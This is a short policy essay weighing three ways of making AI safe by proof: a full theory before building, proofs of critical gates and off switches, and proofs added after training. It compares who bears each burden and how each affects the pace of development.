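People who recommend understanding AI before building it may want a full theory, or proofs of only the most critical parts. Others would let companies train a model first and then prove what they can about it. These approaches differ greatly in the burdens they impose and in who bears them.

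| Version | Main burden | Effect on pace | Who would have to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full theory first | Research of unknown length before anybody builds the system | No competing product until the theory is ready | Every government and company that could train first instead |
| Proof of critical parts | Specifications and proofs for gates, logs and off switches, plus useful actions that the gates block | A roughly constant delay | The developer, or the owners of the equipment that the gates protect |
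| Proof added after training | Checks on every new model, and sometimes lower accuracy or a cancelled release | A constant delay if checks overlap with training, slower growth if they don't | The developer and its investors, or a regulator that can block releases |

A company that insisted on a full theory would have nothing to sell for years, while its competitors would continue without one. Governments could remove that disadvantage only by stopping everyone, so this version depends almost entirely on a halt. The public would also have to accept the halt. Patients, for example, might wait longer for new drugs in return for protection against a danger whose size experts dispute.

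Proving critical parts doesn't require anybody to stop developing AI. A company with a lead of a few months could do much of the work before its rivals caught up, especially now that AI can write the proofs. Protecting against some dangers doesn't even require the AI developer's agreement. For example, the makers of DNA synthesisers could install the verified gate that Omohundro proposed, whichever model designed the sequences. A maker that did this alone might lose customers to one that didn't, but a law covering that one industry could fix this, and would be much easier to pass than a worldwide halt.

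Proof after training is the easiest version for companies to accept, because they can keep their present methods. Proof already works well for ordinary software and small controllers, but not for the model inside a general assistant. If a government required proof that such a model was safe before release, it would in effect ban new assistants until somebody found a way to prove it. Companies in other countries could carry on, so the government would need much the same international agreement as MIRI would.
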